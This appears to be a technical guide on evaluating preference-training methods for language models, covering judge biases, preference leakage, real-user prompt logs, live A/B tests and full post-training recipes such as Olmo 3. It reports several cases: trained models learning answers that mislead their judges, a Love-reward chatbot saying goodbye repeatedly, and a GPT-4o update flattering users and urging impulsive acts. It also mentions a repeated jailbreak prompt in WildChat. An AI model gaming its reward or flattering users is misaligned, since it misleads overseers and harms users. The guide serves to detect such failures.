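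### Answer order, length and the judge's own style

A judge that reads two answers together may favour one position. Suppose it compares 1,000 pairs in both orders. It picks the same answer both times for 800 pairs, the first-shown answer both times for 150, and the second-shown answer both times for 50. The first-shown answer then wins only 55% of all verdicts, even though order determines the choice for 20% of the pairs. If the new method's answer always came first, an equally good baseline would appear to lose 55% to 45%.

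The remedy is to run the judge on both orders of the answers. In an evaluation, the team can average the two verdicts, so that a contradiction counts as a tie. When labelling training pairs, it can drop those whose verdicts contradict each other, as Yu and colleagues did when selecting judgments for the first stage of training their judge. It could also send these pairs to human labellers, since Lambert reports that some studies got the best results by giving people the hard cases and models the rest. Reward models avoid the problem because, as *JudgeBench* (2024) explains, they score each answer separately.

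Long answers can win because they look more thorough, even when the extra text adds nothing. In Sun and colleagues' on-policy experiment, correcting for length removed about a quarter of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. The evaluation should use a length-corrected score and also report average answer lengths. Yu and colleagues balanced their training pairs so that the chosen answer was equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one. This stops length from predicting the label, but it may also discard pairs in which the longer answer really was better.

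Judges also tend to favour answers they wrote themselves. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2, which has a GPT-4 judge, with LMArena's human votes and found that the judge's own model ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval. This result covers one model on two leaderboards, so it is weak evidence of the bias's usual size. The simplest precaution is to use a judge that wrote none of the answers being compared. This matters especially for mixed pairs, because a judge that wrote the external answers may choose them too often.

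### Leakage between related models

A judge can also favour a model trained on its outputs, which Li and colleagues call preference leakage. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained models in pairwise comparisons.

For each student, the leakage score compares its win rate $W_{\text{own}}$ under the related judge with its average win rate $\bar W$ under both judges. The final score is the average of this quantity over the two students:

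$$\frac{W_{\text{own}}-\bar W}{\bar W}$$

If each student wins 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the other's, the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it depended strongly on how the judge and the source of the training data were related:

| Relation or training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model, SFT on its answers | 23.6% |
| Data written by a model that had trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
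| Different model from the same series | 8.9% |
| Different series from the same company | 2.8% |
| Same model, but used only to label pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

The last row most closely matches a study that samples answers from its own SFT model and has a judge label them. Leakage was much weaker there than after SFT, but 5.2% still corresponds to win rates of about 53% and 47% under the two judges, a gap as large as many reported differences between methods. If the new method and the baseline train on the same labels, some of the leakage will cancel, but a method that fits the labels more closely may still benefit more.

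Leakage was strongest in the smallest student models, those with 1 to 3 billion parameters, so a gain in a university study that comes partly from leakage could shrink as the models grow. Leakage also affected writing and programming more than mathematics.

Part of the preference appears to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. But paraphrasing didn't help in a test against human labels, which measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured its students than wrongly rejected them. This gap was 17.8 percentage points without a remedy, 18.7 with paraphrasing, and 7.3 after the researchers adjusted the judge's scores using a held-out set. Choosing an unrelated judge is easier, though many developers don't disclose what they trained their models on.

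The students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had leakage scores close to zero (−0.1% for Mistral and 1.7% for Qwen). This could mean that neither judge favoured its own student, or that both favoured the same style, because the score only detects preferences on which the two judges differ.

### What a judge's benchmark score predicts

RewardBench 2 tests whether a judge or reward model can pick the one good answer out of four, mostly on real users' prompts that earlier benchmarks hadn't included. To see whether a high score is useful in practice, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven other benchmarks. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its choices.

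The score was much less useful for predicting training results. The researchers used 17 of the reward models to train the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The SFT model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and DPO raised this to 60.3. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced roughly the same result as DPO, so above a certain level a better score made little difference.

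Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the language model. They were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tülu 3 but was post-trained differently. Malik and colleagues conclude that a high score is necessary but not sufficient, and recommend copying the training recipe of a good reward model instead of using the finished model. If this also holds for DPO labels, labelling and evaluation call for different judges. A model closely related to the trained model may be the better labeller, while the evaluator should be unrelated to it.

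RewardBench 2 may be a fairly good guide for the first round of on-policy DPO, because picking the best and worst of four sampled answers is more like the best-of-16 test than like PPO. By contrast, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training.

Agreement with a trusted judge can be just as misleading. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from Meta and Yale, treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate it, then used those judges as the reward in reinforcement learning. Agreement here is corrected for chance, with 100 as the maximum:

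| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, without reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, without reasoning, with written criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, with reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, with reasoning, first trained on gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |

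The two 4-billion-parameter judges had almost the same agreement but led to opposite results. When the researchers read the answers, they found that even the rising scores were false, because the models had stopped doing what users asked and had learned a kind of answer that misled the judge. This kind of answer also misled other judges. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 as judge, one of these 8-billion-parameter models beat the reference model about 90% of the time.

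### A checking procedure

The following checks cover the errors above at moderate cost:

1. Choose the labelling judge and the evaluation judge from different model families, and make sure that neither wrote any of the answers.
2. Run every comparison in both orders, and report how often the verdict changes.
3. Repeat the final comparison with a second evaluation judge from a third family, and report both results.
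4. Have people label 400 of the final comparisons without knowing which method produced which answer.
5. Read 100 of the trained model's answers in full.

If two evaluation judges disagree about which method is better, it isn't safe to report a gain. Even if they agree, they may share a bias because they trained on similar data, learned from the same stronger model, or picked up the same human preference for long answers. Suppose each judge is right on 80% of pairs. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 68% of pairs (both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%). If they actually agree on 95%, they must both be wrong on 17.5%, so very high agreement can be a sign of shared errors. High correlations, like those between Mahadik and colleagues' two judges, therefore don't show that people would have ranked the settings the same way.

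**The human audit.** If the judge agrees with people on 70% of 400 pairs, the 95% margin of error is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{400}} \approx 0.045$$

The true rate is therefore probably between 65.5% and 74.5%. Halving the margin would take 1,600 pairs. The formula assumes independent pairs, so each should come from a different prompt. Labelling 400 pairs would cost roughly $400 to $4,000.

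A second person should label at least some of the pairs, because whether 70% agreement between the judge and a person is good depends on how often people agree with each other. If two equally skilled people agree 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, each picks the better answer about 82% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with either of them on only about 82% of pairs.

The direction of the disagreements matters more than their number. Suppose the judge and the people disagree on 100 of the 400 pairs, so agreement is 75%. If the judge picks the new method in 50 of these and the baseline in the other 50, its errors cancel and the win rate is about right. If it picks the new method in 70 and the baseline in 30, it overstates the new method's win rate by 40/400, or 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The team can also count how often the judge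 picked the longer answer in these disagreements.

**Reading the answers.** The audit has to use answers from the finished models, because training can produce kinds of answers that were rare or absent when the team chose its judge, as happened in Liu, Yu and colleagues' study. Reading 100 answers gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a problem that affects 3% of them.

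## Testing on prompts from real users

Even a judge that agrees closely with people can compare two methods only on the prompts it receives. If those prompts differ from the requests that a laboratory's users send, the method that wins in the study may be the worse one in the laboratory's product. Prompts from real users reduce this risk, and several large collections are public. But the people who wrote these prompts were not typical users of AI assistants, so researchers have to clean the prompts and adjust the mix of topics.

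### Public conversation logs

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. In return, users let the researchers collect and publish their conversations. Users didn't need an account but had to accept a consent agreement and then a second confirmation. Such a service is expensive to run, and the team suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 for budget reasons.

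Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a set of conversations from a free website where visitors could talk to one model or compare two. The comparison part, Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena. Visitors consented by accepting the terms of use. About half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, which is weak by current standards. Zheng and colleagues point out that the prompts are valuable on their own, because other models can write new answers to them.

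| Collection | Period | Conversations | Users (mostly counted by IP address) | Human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | April 2023 to April 2024 | 1,039,785 | 204,736 | No |
| WildChat-4.8M, after one team's cleaning | March 2023 to July 2025 | 2,522,330 | 1,830,631 | No |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | 1,000,000 | 210,479 | No |
| Chatbot Arena Conversations | 2023 | 33,000 | 13,383 | Yes |

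A later Arena release contains about 100,000 comparisons with their prompts, according to Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

The figures for WildChat-4.8M, an extended version of WildChat, come from *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's conversations with chatbots change over time. The researchers found huge spikes in daily traffic late in the log, so they used only conversations from before September 2024, the month OpenAI added its first reasoning model to ChatGPT. The more reliable part of the log is therefore weak evidence of how people use current assistants.

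### How the topics differ from ordinary use

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard had a language model sort messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by topic, without any person reading them. By mid-2025, practical guidance such as tutoring and how-to advice made up about 29% of messages, while writing and seeking information each made up 24%. Over the whole year studied, programming made up only 4.2%, and games and role play 0.4%.

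The public logs are quite different. In a sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations, 61.9% were requests for help with writing or for creative writing, and only 6.3% were for factual information. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the most common subjects were programming and software. Many visitors to the website where these conversations were collected came to test the models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early.

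Each log also has distinctive clusters of requests. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing the logs, found that WildChat has many requests for help with prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and that LMSYS-Chat-1M has a cluster of chemistry conversations.

Some of the gap between WildChat and ChatGPT may come from differences in how categories are defined. For example, Chatterji and colleagues count brainstorming as practical guidance, while another classifier might count it as creative writing. A team can avoid this by using the ChatGPT study's classifier, since the researchers published its instructions along with labels for 100,000 WildChat messages. On 149 messages, the classifier agreed with the most common human label at a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.47 between pairs of people.

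ChatGPT's topic shares aren't the right target for every laboratory. The sample excludes business accounts, people who opted out of having their messages used for training, and users who gave their age as under 18. Technical help also fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages to about 5% in a year, which Chatterji and colleagues think may reflect the growth of coding tools outside ChatGPT. They cite an analysis in which 33% of work-related conversations with Claude dealt with programming. A study should therefore state which assistant, period and group of users its topic shares represent.

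### Turning a log into a test set

The procedure has eight steps:

1. Choose a target population and find its topic shares.
2. Remove duplicates and automated traffic.
3. Remove private information.
4. Split the prompts by date, and keep each user's prompts on one side of the split.
5. Lock the newer prompts away as a test set.
6. Label the topics and sample test prompts to match the target shares.
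7. Once all settings are final, have both trained models answer the test prompts.
8. Report the win rate for each topic as well as the weighted average.

**Duplicates.** A few users can have a large influence on a log. In WildChat, 211 users sent one jailbreak prompt (a text meant to make a model ignore its safety rules) 3,903 times. When cleaning WildChat-4.8M, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* removed 3,099 hashed IP addresses that accounted for 677,000 conversations, or about 218 each. Zheng and colleagues also found scripted prompts in their log that share a template but differ in a few words, which exact matching won't catch. Limiting the number of prompts per address and per template helps with both problems.

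The *Olmo 3* team needed such a limit when it prepared chat data for reinforcement learning, drawn partly from WildChat-4.8M. In an intermediate set of 57,819 examples, four characters from one video game each appeared between 957 and 1,284 times. The team capped every character at 10 examples.

**Harmful requests.** Which requests count as harmful depends heavily on the filter. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and Detoxify flagged 8.12%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used WildChat's own tags to exclude adversarial, explicit and unclear conversations. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of ordinary use. But a new preference method could make a model more willing to help with harmful requests, so a team that removes these requests from its main test should put them in a separate safety test.

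**Private information.** Zhao and colleagues used automatic tools to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details, and replaced IP addresses with codes. These tools can miss things, so a team should check again before it publishes examples or sends prompts to an outside company. A team that runs an open judge on its own computers doesn't need to send the prompts out.

Splitting prompts by date imitates how a laboratory trains on past requests and then serves future ones. A team could choose its settings on WildChat prompts from 2023 and test on prompts from January to August 2024. Someone who isn't training the models should withhold the test prompts until the settings are final.

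A public log can't be completely sealed, because developers may already have trained on it. The SFT data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, for example, included 83,054 WildChat prompts. A team that starts from this model can search its published training data for the test prompts. It can use the Olmo 3 team's own rule for removing overlap, which counts a match when at least half of the eight-word sequences in a test item also occur in a training example. This check isn't possible for models with undisclosed training data, but if both methods start from the same checkpoint, they at least share any advantage from earlier exposure.

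**Irrelevant topics.** For the DPO stage of its reasoning model, the Olmo 3 team drew about 20% of its prompts (40,701 of 200,000) from WildChat. It used the ChatGPT study's categories to remove or reduce topics that didn't suit the model, such as requests for images and excessive greetings. The team reports that this filtering improved the model's behaviour, but the evidence is an informal "vibe test" on questions the team wrote.

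In a separate SFT experiment, adding examples with real prompts from WildChat and OpenAssistant to a base set of 100,000 raised the AlpacaEval score from 19.0 to 38.5, but lowered the score on the programming test HumanEval from 35.4 to 28.7. Some of the change could come from having more data. Real prompts can evidently help with chat and do harm elsewhere, which is another reason to report each topic separately.

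### How topic shares can reverse a result

If topic $k$ has share $s_k$ in the target population and the new method wins a fraction $w_k$ of comparisons on that topic, its overall win rate is:

$$W = \sum_k s_k w_k$$

The win rates in this example are invented. The topic shares combine categories from the WildChat and ChatGPT studies, so they are only roughly comparable:

| Topic | New method's win rate | WildChat share | ChatGPT share, mid-2024 | ChatGPT share, mid-2025 |
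|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 56% | 62% | 36% | 24% |
| Information and advice | 45% | 20% | 43% | 53% |
| Programming, mathematics and data | 52% | 13% | 12% | 5% |
| Other | 50% | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| **Overall win rate** | – | **53.0%** | **50.3%** | **48.9%** |

The new method beats the baseline on the WildChat mix, roughly ties with it on the 2024 ChatGPT mix and loses on the 2025 mix, even though neither model has changed. If the study reports the four win rates separately, a laboratory can weight them by its own topic shares, which it may not want to publish.

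Reweighting also makes the result less precise. Suppose the win rates come from 1,000 prompts in WildChat's proportions. The unweighted 53.0% then has a 95% margin of error of 3.1 points. Reweighting to the 2025 shares increases the margin to 4.5 points, because more than half of the weight then goes to only 200 prompts about information and advice. A test with about 460 prompts in the right proportions would be equally precise. Public logs are large enough for the team to sample in the 2025 proportions from the start. If 530 of the 1,000 prompts are about information and advice and 240 are about writing, the margin returns to 3.1 points.

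With 1,000 prompts, neither 53.0% nor 48.9% is clearly different from 50%. Results for single topics need even more data, because a team needs about 780 prompts on each topic to have an 80% chance of detecting a method's true win rate of 45%.

### What logged prompts cannot show

A log records how users reacted to the answers they received, but not how they would react to new ones. Those reactions are also hard to interpret. Chatterji and colleagues asked people and GPT-5 to read users' messages and judge whether the users were satisfied. Agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.20 between pairs of people and 0.14 between GPT-5 and the most common human label.

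Conversations with more than one turn, which make up about 41% of WildChat, are also hard to reuse because the user's second message responds to the old model's answer. If the new model answers the first request differently, the recorded follow-up may make no sense. A team can keep the recorded conversation up to some point and test only the next answer, but the new model then has to continue from another model's answers, and may do better or worse than it would after its own.

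These tests don't measure long-term effects. A judge might prefer an answer that flatters the user or does all of a student's homework, and only the user's later behaviour would show whether it was useful.

### Live tests at Meta and OpenAI

Companies can observe some of these reactions in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a model and compares what they do. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe such a test of Meta's chatbot. Users could mark an answer with a heart, called a Love reaction, and did so for about 0.1% of answers. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions. It then trained versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted Love reactions, varying only the weight of the Love reward. At least a million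 prompts went to each version:

| Version | Weight of the Love reward | Love reactions per million answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1,097 (+9.7%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1,280 (+28%) | −16% | 2.8% |

The use of "bye" increased because people often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, which had taught the reward model to favour goodbyes. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who wasn't leaving. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

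The 28% increase is well beyond chance, but the 9.7% increase is less certain. Meta assigned users to versions at random but calculated significance as if every prompt were independent. Some people send many more prompts and leave hearts much more often than others, so the true uncertainty is greater than Meta calculated. The reported p-value of 0.034 would rise above 0.05 if the variance were 17% higher than assumed.

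The team had also trained on the signal it measured, so a rise in Love reactions doesn't show that the answers were better in other ways. In an analysis of ordinary use, Han and colleagues found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to return in the second week. That is only a correlation, and the extra hearts a model gets by saying goodbye may not make anyone more likely to return. The gains were largest in role play, relationship support and casual chat, so the overall result would again depend on the mix of topics.

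Han and colleagues also tested whether fixed prompts could predict live results. They had ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and scored the answers with the Love reward model. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions measured in live tests. Logged prompts can therefore predict a particular live outcome quite well, given a reward model trained on that outcome. But the team hadn't trained any of the ten versions to increase Love reactions, so the prediction could be less reliable for a model that has learned to exploit the reward model.

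Few university groups could run a test like Meta's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase in a reaction as rare as a Love reaction, they would need about 1.6 million prompts for each version. A service with WildChat's traffic would take about 16 months to collect enough prompts for two versions. Showing people two answers side by side requires far less data, since about 780 votes are enough to detect a true win rate of 55%. The votes also measure how people react to the new answers, but not how they behave later.

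A bad model can also pass live tests. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had started to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says that the changes weakened its main reward signal (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). It also says that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have contributed to the problem (quoted in Willison, 2025).

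*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article about the episode, reports that OpenAI's offline tests missed the problem, but some expert testers felt before the release that the model was slightly off. The company went ahead because the A/B test results were good. According to Interconnects, those tests measured engagement time and thumbs ratings, among other outcomes, so OpenAI, like Meta, was partly measuring what it had rewarded in training.

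A university study can guard against the same mistake without a live test. It can directly measure sycophancy before and after preference training, and report any concerns that people raise when they read the answers, even if the win rate went up.

### The dispute over Arena

LMArena is the closest outsiders can get to a live test, because its visitors vote on new answers to their own prompts. In 2025, Singh and colleagues argued that its rankings favoured a few large companies. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had submitted its own models and had complained that Arena showed one of them too rarely, while others came from universities and Ai2.

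The first complaint was that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the top rating would still be about two standard deviations above the average by luck alone. Reporting only the best of many settings inflates results in the same way.

The researchers also found that Arena gave companies very different amounts of data. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena-Hard consists of Arena prompts, so this result shows that the data help on similar prompts, but it doesn't show how much any company gained in the live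 ranking.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejects part of the criticism as unsupported by evidence. It confirms that it shows the best models more often, but says it does this for every provider, to give visitors a better experience. The two sides agree that some models receive more comparisons, but disagree on whether this is fair.

Willison quotes an earlier reply about private testing, in which Arena says it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. He objects that a company can still test dozens of versions and release the one with the highest score. New votes after the release would remove the part of that version's lead that came from luck. But if it scored highest because Arena's visitors liked its style, it would keep that advantage, even if other users didn't share that preference.

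Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score, limit the number of private versions (to three at a time, for example) and apply the same rules for removing models to all providers. A preference-learning study that uses Arena data should likewise report how many versions it tested, and train the baseline on the same Arena data as the new method. It should also include test prompts from another source, such as WildChat, because a gain that appears only on Arena prompts may come from adapting to Arena's visitors.

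## Testing the method inside a complete post-training recipe

The tests described so far evaluate a model right after preference training, but a laboratory usually trains the model further before releasing it. A university group can measure how much of a gain remains after this further training by replacing the preference stage of a published recipe with its own method and rerunning all the later stages.

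### How later stages change a result

Suppose a team trains three models from the same SFT checkpoint and gets these (invented) scores:

| Preference stage | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 56 |
| DPO | 54 | 58 |
| New method | 56 | 58 |

The new method scores 2 points higher than DPO before RLVR, but the two score the same after it. Preference training still adds 2 points to the final model, so a laboratory should keep that stage, but it has no reason to switch from DPO to the new method.

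A new method's lead can disappear when reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches the same thing. If the method mainly stops a model from putting answers in the wrong format, RLVR will probably do that too, because a badly formatted answer earns no reward. A later training stage can also weaken one skill while improving another. When *Olmo 3* ran reinforcement learning only on precise instructions, scores on IFEval rose but scores on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval fell. Mixing in other kinds of data, including chat, prevented the fall.

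A loss can turn into a gain if preference training gives the next stage more to work with. Many recipes use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of $G$ answers to each problem and a program gives each one a reward $r_i$. Training then makes an answer more or less probable according to its advantage, which in Olmo 3's version is:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

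If three of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Suppose a model solves the hardest fifth of its problems in only 0.1% of attempts, and a preference method raises this to 2%. Average accuracy over all the problems rises by less than 0.4 points. But the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts at a hard problem rises from 1.6% to 28%, so GRPO can learn from far more of the hard problems. Even if the method lowered accuracy on easier problems by a point, the model could still be more accurate after RLVR than one trained without the method.

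Answer length can matter in a similar way. For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, the team limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers in the chat data to 100 tokens. The limit lowered mathematics benchmark scores after DPO but led to a better model after reinforcement learning. The team suspects that the 7-billion-parameter model made better use of the 8,000-token limit on answers because it had learned to be concise.

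### What DPO added to Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* includes a direct test of whether DPO still helps when RLVR follows. The team took its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and ran 1,000 steps of RLVR twice, once from the SFT checkpoint and once from the DPO checkpoint. These are average scores on ten benchmarks:

| | Without RLVR | With RLVR | Added by RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 71.9 | 1.8 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 | 1.4 |
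| Added by DPO | 2.6 | 2.2 | −0.4 |

DPO adds 2.6 points over SFT before RLVR. After RLVR, the model that started from DPO is still 2.2 points ahead of the one that started from SFT, so most of DPO's gain remains. The interaction between the two stages is the difference between these gains, −0.4 points (−0.3 if computed before rounding). The team writes that reinforcement learning brings a larger improvement after DPO than directly after SFT, but in these results the improvement is slightly smaller.

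The evaluations come from one run, but the team had separately measured how much scores vary when the same model is evaluated on a benchmark three times. Those measurements suggest a standard deviation of about 0.2 points for each ten-benchmark average, 0.3 for a gap between two averages and 0.4 for the interaction. (This assumes that AIME 2025, which the team didn't list, varies as much as AIME 2024.) The 2.2-point gain is therefore far larger than evaluation noise, but the interaction could easily be zero. Variation between training runs would add to the uncertainty.

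Individual benchmarks changed much more than the average:

| Benchmark | Added by DPO before RLVR | Added by DPO after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| HumanEvalPlus (programming) | +3.2 | +2.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | +5.1 | +1.8 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | +5.0 | +3.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | +2.7 | −0.2 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | −0.4 | +3.6 |
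| GPQA (science) | +2.8 | +7.5 |
| AGI Eval (exam questions) | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | −2.0 | −0.5 |

Nearly two thirds of DPO's advantage disappeared on LiveCodeBench, and all of it disappeared on ZebraLogic. On BigBenchHard, a slight loss became a clear gain. All three changes are larger than evaluation noise normally produces. The rise on GPQA is less certain because GPQA scores vary a lot between runs.

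In a post about *Olmo 3*, Lambert argues that many early open reasoning models probably lost performance by leaving out preference training. The *Olmo 3* comparison supports keeping a DPO stage in that recipe. It doesn't show whether a new method would keep its lead over DPO in the full recipe, because both models with a preference stage used DPO.

### Scores before reinforcement learning can mislead

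Skipping the later stages means assuming that the model with the best score before them will also be the best at the end. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption for SFT. According to the paper, separate teams run SFT and reinforcement learning in many companies, and each tries to improve its own scores.

Researchers from Meta and Virginia Tech trained Llama 3 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Qwen3 4B with SFT, varying the amount of data, the length of the examples and the number of passes over them. They then trained the models on mathematics problems with GRPO. They tested every model on seven mathematics benchmarks and averaged the results over 64 attempts. For each SFT recipe, they ran reinforcement learning at least four times and reported the best result, so the final scores partly reflect luck.

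For Llama, scores after SFT explained 43% of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning. Better SFT models tended to do better at the end, but with many exceptions. In one comparison on the MATH-500 benchmark, training on varied examples without repetition left the model 5% behind after SFT and 5.94% ahead after reinforcement learning. In one experiment with Qwen3, every SFT dataset raised the score before reinforcement learning, but several led to a worse final model than skipping SFT.

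Kang and colleagues looked for a better predictor and found one in pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct. If a model makes $n$ attempts and $c$ are correct, the estimate for $k$ attempts is:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

A problem with 4 correct answers in 256 attempts adds only 1.6% to ordinary accuracy (pass@1), but its pass@64 is 69%. The measure thus gives credit for rare successes, which GRPO can make more common. These are the rank correlations between each prediction and the final score:

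| Prediction from | Llama, varied training settings | Mistral, varied training settings | Llama, varied datasets | Mistral, varied datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Loss on held-out SFT examples | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |

The loss can't be compared fairly across datasets, because each has its own kind of held-out examples. It also differs from the DPO validation loss, which Mahadik and colleagues found to be a poor guide for choosing settings.

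These correlations come only from mathematics, with 10 to 17 SFT models in each column. Kang and colleagues didn't test DPO, so it is uncertain how well pass@64 would rank preference methods. The one relevant case in *Olmo 3* fits the pattern, since DPO raised pass@k on AIME for $k$ up to 32, and the DPO model was also better on AIME after RLVR. Predictions are probably less accurate when methods differ by only a point or two, as preference methods often do.

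Preference training can also reverse the ranking of two SFT models. Geng and Lambert (2026) report in *Research in the Wild*, their slides about working on Olmo 3, that one SFT model scored lower than another but was far ahead after both went through DPO. They give no scores, so this is an observation from practice rather than a measured effect. They add that researchers study preference training in isolation, while a laboratory is changing the rest of its pipeline at the same time.

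A new method could win or lose partly because of the SFT checkpoint it starts from. If a laboratory chose which checkpoint to release based on how well it worked with DPO, starting from that checkpoint gives DPO an advantage. Repeating the comparison from a second SFT checkpoint, such as one trained with a different learning rate, would show whether the result depends on the checkpoint.

### Replacing one stage of a published recipe

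The full test has seven steps:

1. Run the recipe's evaluation code on its released models, and check that the scores match the published ones.
2. Retrain the original preference stage from the released SFT checkpoint.
3. Rerun all later stages, and compare the result with the released final model.
4. Replace only the preference stage with the new method, using the same tuning budget for both methods.
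5. Rerun all later stages after the new method.
6. Also run the later stages directly from the SFT checkpoint, without a preference stage.
7. Compare the final models on general benchmarks, safety and answer length.

A group is unlikely to reproduce the published scores exactly because models sample their answers at random. In the Olmo 3 team's repeated tests, the standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA but only 0.25 on MATH. If the published score is an average of three runs and the group makes one run, the two scores should usually be within about 3.4 points of each other on GPQA and 0.6 on MATH. A larger difference suggests a problem with the prompt format, sampling settings or software. The group should find the cause before training anything, because the same problem could distort the whole comparison.

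Researchers should use their own rerun of the recipe as the baseline for the new method, because the released model may have benefited from choices that outsiders can't repeat. The Olmo 3 team, for example, swept learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO, then chose checkpoints partly by average score and partly by informal "vibe tests". An outside group needs a written rule for choosing checkpoints and should apply it to both the new method and the baseline.

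Some recipes use the current model to select data for the next stage. Before RLVR on its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the Olmo 3 team had the starting checkpoint attempt each problem eight times and removed problems it solved more than five times. A group comparing two methods can apply this rule separately to each method's model, which is closer to what a laboratory would do, or give both models the same problems, so that differences in the problems don't affect the comparison. The choice made little difference for Olmo 3, where the SFT model did about equally well on problems filtered with either checkpoint.

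The settings for the recipe's later reinforcement learning stage suit the model that the original preference stage produced. If the new method makes the model's answers much longer, for instance, a limit on answer length will affect that model more. The main comparison should keep the published settings, but a small search over the most important ones, with the same budget for each method, would show whether they put the new method at a disadvantage.

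Carrying more than one checkpoint into the next training stage also helps. The Olmo 3 Instruct team ran reinforcement learning from two DPO models, one with the best average score and another that scored slightly lower but gave better answers in the vibe test. The team made the final choice only afterward. A group could do the same with the two best checkpoints from each method.

### Safety and length in the final model

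The stage-by-stage results in *Olmo 3* show why the last step has to cover more than one average. Each cell gives the scores after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 7B reasoning | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 65.8 → 67.7 → 70.7 |
| 32B reasoning | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 | 64.8 → 65.3 → 68.8 |
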